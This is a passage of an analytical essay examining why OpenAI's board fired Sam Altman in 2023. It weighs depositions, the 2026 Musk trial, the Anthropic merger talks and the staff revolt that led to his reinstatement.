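The review has drawn heavy criticism. OpenAI released only a summary, not a full report. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings, which a person with direct knowledge called an "outright lie". Zilis testified that the firm had not shared what really happened with the public. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in announcing that the board had not fired its chief executive over unsafe products. But the review largely agreed with both the fired directors' critics and their defenders in court about the cause of the firing. Toner, who thinks Altman deserved dismissal, also attributes it to lost trust.

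The trial did not settle the matter. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) explained that the jury found Musk had three years to sue and had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

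The jurors therefore never weighed the merits. Even if they had, they would have decided whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk's lawyers brought up the firing to attack Altman's credibility, and the jury did not need to decide why it happened.

### Speed, or honesty about safety?

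The directors' complaint about honesty was separate from their complaint about safety. If Altman had told them plainly that the safety board had approved only one of three enhancements, and that Microsoft had gone ahead in India without approval, they might still have objected to the releases, but they would have had no grounds to call him dishonest. Their complaint about honesty would stand even if every model had turned out to be perfectly safe. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, made this point about GPT-4 Turbo. He told the jury that if Molo's version of events was true, a board could not accept such conduct even from the maker of a safe model.

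By this test, the safety-review allegations are complaints about honesty. They also fit WilmerHale's finding, since a director can feel misled about a review without believing the product is dangerous. The remaining evidence that the directors fired Altman to slow AI down is Bloomberg's unnamed source, the Journal's anonymous account of a clash, and one paper that Sutskever disliked. The directors could be hiding such a motive, but Sutskever would then have had to leave it out of a confidential memo to the very people he was trying to persuade.

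There is much better evidence that worry about AI made the directors judge Altman's candour more strictly. The New Yorker reported Sutskever's conclusion that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". McCauley connected the board's weak oversight to rising stakes, and the two executives who complained to the directors framed their complaints partly around who should lead the company to AGI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) adds that some directors read the memos in light of the responsibilities Altman's role gave him.

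It is harder to tell how much difference this made. Mowshowitz argues that any responsible board would have fired a chief executive who did these things, and lying to one director about another would alarm the board of an ordinary company. But Murati and WilmerHale accepted that trust had broken down or that Altman had been deceptive, and still didn't think he had to go. In a case that close, a belief that the company might build something catastrophic could easily have changed the outcome of the vote.

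## What do the five days after the firing show?

The five days offer some evidence that the directors put OpenAI's mission above the company's survival, but little evidence that they wanted to slow AI development. Altman came back mainly because nearly all the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft and the directors never gave them a convincing reason to stay.

### The remark about destroying OpenAI

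At a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he definitely did not think she was right in November 2023.

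Toner doesn't dispute making the remark. She explained it to the Journal in December 2023, in an interview that Kanebridge News republished as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. A lawyer for OpenAI had warned that the directors could be in breach of their fiduciary duties, their legal obligations to the organisation, if the company fell apart. She understood him to be claiming that they were legally required to resign immediately, and took this as an "intimidation tactic". She said she meant that AGI could benefit humanity without OpenAI continuing to exist. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

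OpenAI's own 2018 charter supports her on the principle. In it, the company wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if any safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI had therefore already accepted in public that its mission might one day require it to stop trying to build AGI first.

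It is unclear whether OpenAI's collapse in November 2023 would have served its mission. Most of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued their work under Altman, with no nonprofit board overseeing them. A director who wanted AI development to slow down would have gained little from that.

A text message from Murati to Altman reveals more about the directors' priorities. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that in the early hours of Monday 20 November, Murati told Altman the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was by then working for his return, so she may have made the directors sound more reckless than they were. If she described their view fairly, though, they were afraid of Altman controlling AGI. That fits the idea that worry about AI made them less willing to overlook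 dishonesty, but it isn't evidence of their views on the pace of development.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

OpenAI's board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Dario Amodei ran. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* reported during the crisis that the directors had raised the idea while trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei declined both the job and the merger.

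Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call that weekend, but he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive" and Toner as the most supportive, though he couldn't say definitely that anybody had argued for a merger. The talks ended very quickly.

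Toner publicly rejected this account when the deposition came out. She wrote that she "wasn't the one" who made the call with Anthropic happen, and disputed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her denial but wrongly reports that Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger.

In testimony the jury heard in May 2026, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said, according to Field and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Her testimony doesn't contradict her denial, since a director can think an option worth discussing without supporting it. Her account still differs from Sutskever's on the mood of the calls, and nobody has produced a recording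 or minutes that would settle the disagreement.

The approach to Amodei is reasonable evidence that the directors wanted someone who took AI risk seriously. The Information recounted that he and Daniela had left OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the speed and possible dangers of the technology. But he was also one of the few outsiders who could have taken over at a weekend's notice, because he had held a senior job at OpenAI. A merger would have combined two of the leading AI developers, which might have eased the race between them or produced one company that moved faster than either.

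### The lawyer's questions about Toner

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, used Sutskever's deposition to connect Toner to Anthropic. She asked him to confirm that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and that Daniela and Dario Amodei were both at Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first but agreed with the rest. Eddy next asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and later about the merger. Sutskever's own lawyer objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy answered that they related to the firing.

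Her questions established who knew whom, which was already public. An ordinary company might well want its directors to disclose such ties before discussing a merger with that competitor.

Eddy did not establish that Toner had acted for Anthropic or for Karnofsky. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether any director had heard from Anthropic in November 2023, he said he had come across speculation but nothing definitive. A plot on Anthropic's behalf is also unlikely because Sutskever, who first brought the complaints about Altman to Toner, was the director most opposed to the merger.

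Eddy was hinting at a conflict of interest. Even if that suspicion were correct, it would support a different story from McMillan and Seetharaman's feature, which was about a belief that had split an industry. Someone secretly helping a competitor would want OpenAI weakened regardless of what she thought about the dangers of AI.

### The search for a chief executive

Two months before the board appointed Emmett Shear, he said publicly that he favoured slowing AI development, though not pausing it completely. Taken alone, his appointment could suggest that the board wanted to slow down.

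But The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* reports that after Amodei refused, the directors turned to Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang before settling on Shear. Friedman had run GitHub, the software-hosting company, when it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Neither was an obvious choice if the directors' aim was to hold AI back.

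The directors were also in a hurry. Toner testified that Murati had told them she didn't want to stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. On Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place by the end of the night and had found a "rando twitch guy". The board had approached at least three other people that weekend, so it was probably not choosing mainly by philosophy. Shear's views evidently didn't deter the directors, but he accepted the job only with their backing for commercialising OpenAI's models.

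### Why Altman came back

The feature presented Altman's return as a sign of the limits of effective altruism's influence. That is a fair description of the result, since Toner and McCauley both lost their seats. It is a much weaker explanation, because the people who forced the board out had reasons that would have applied whatever the directors believed.

The most powerful pressure came from the staff. About 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman and Greg Brockman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. Field reported that the employees said the process by which the board removed the two men had "undermined our mission and company". They also objected to the board replacing Murati after two days, and cited Toner's remark about the company's destruction. The employees were themselves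 appealing to the mission, so the letter is poor evidence of a revolt against the idea that safety should come first.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the threat believable by offering to hire every OpenAI employee, which meant that the staff could leave together and keep working on the same technology. Nadella testified that he had worried about Altman and Brockman starting a new company, and "just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band". Heath reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, in texts with Altman and Nadella, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

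Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but they hadn't yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The Information reported that the sale was back on track within about a day of his reinstatement and could involve $1 billion or more of stock. No one can say how many people signed for the money, and some surely signed out of loyalty or because everyone around them had.

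In the 2024 interview that The Verge summarised, Toner said employees supported Altman because they heard that either he would return with a new board or the company would be destroyed, and they didn't want it to fall apart. She said many also feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Toner has an obvious interest in this account, but Murati's testimony supports part of it. Robertson and colleagues quote Murati as saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

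The directors did little to offer the staff another view of the firing. In a statement on the Sunday, they defended it as "the only path" to protect the mission and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency", but gave no examples. The revolt surprised the directors, according to people who spoke to the Journal in December 2023.

The board struggled partly because its best witness had changed sides. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, yet she told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on" what seems to have been the board's Sunday statement. Toner complained that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati answered that the board hadn't followed a process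 that people could trust or been open about it. These complaints are compatible, since Murati could have helped the board by speaking up, and the board should have found out whether she would before it acted.

Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", Heath reported. He owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, although he testified that he wasn't concerned about losing them. His change of mind was embarrassing for the other directors, but with Altman and Brockman off the board, they could still outvote him three to one. They held out until late on Tuesday, then gave way because their majority was no use if nearly all of OpenAI's employees left.

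### Belief, power and procedure

The directors made procedural mistakes that had nothing to do with effective altruism. Toner agreed in her deposition that the board had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, had not pulled their personnel files, and had not asked Microsoft or other investors for their views. This fits Sutskever's view that the board was inexperienced and had rushed. Platformer wrote at the time that the board had "botched its role badly", but warned against simply blaming OpenAI's unusual structure for what happened.

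Better procedure might still not have been enough, because the board could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't stop the staff from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. Nadella boasted during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained at the trial that he had meant computing power below, products such as Copilot above and access to the models around them. He said he was reassuring customers who feared everything would collapse if OpenAI disappeared. Shivon Zilis, the former director, took the phrase to mean complete control and found it "terrifying". A board of bankers with no interest in AI risk would probably have faced the same revolt if it had fired a popular chief executive without explanation, weeks before a large share sale, while a rich partner was offering everyone a job.

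Belief did matter in the longer struggle over who sat on the board. Before the firing, OpenAI had considered adding several AI safety experts as directors, including Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead, which helped to deadlock the board. After Altman returned, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce whom Altman had previously suggested as a director, became chairman. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's independence. The crisis ended the deadlock, and the safety experts did not get the seats.

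Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on such schemes working as intended. Effective altruism was probably not the reason for OpenAI's structure, since OpenAI was a nonprofit before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. But Tallinn's point about voluntary governance is important, because a company's employees and business partners can make its promise to put humanity ahead of its investors impossible to enforce. Toner and McCauley similarly argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments needed to regulate them.
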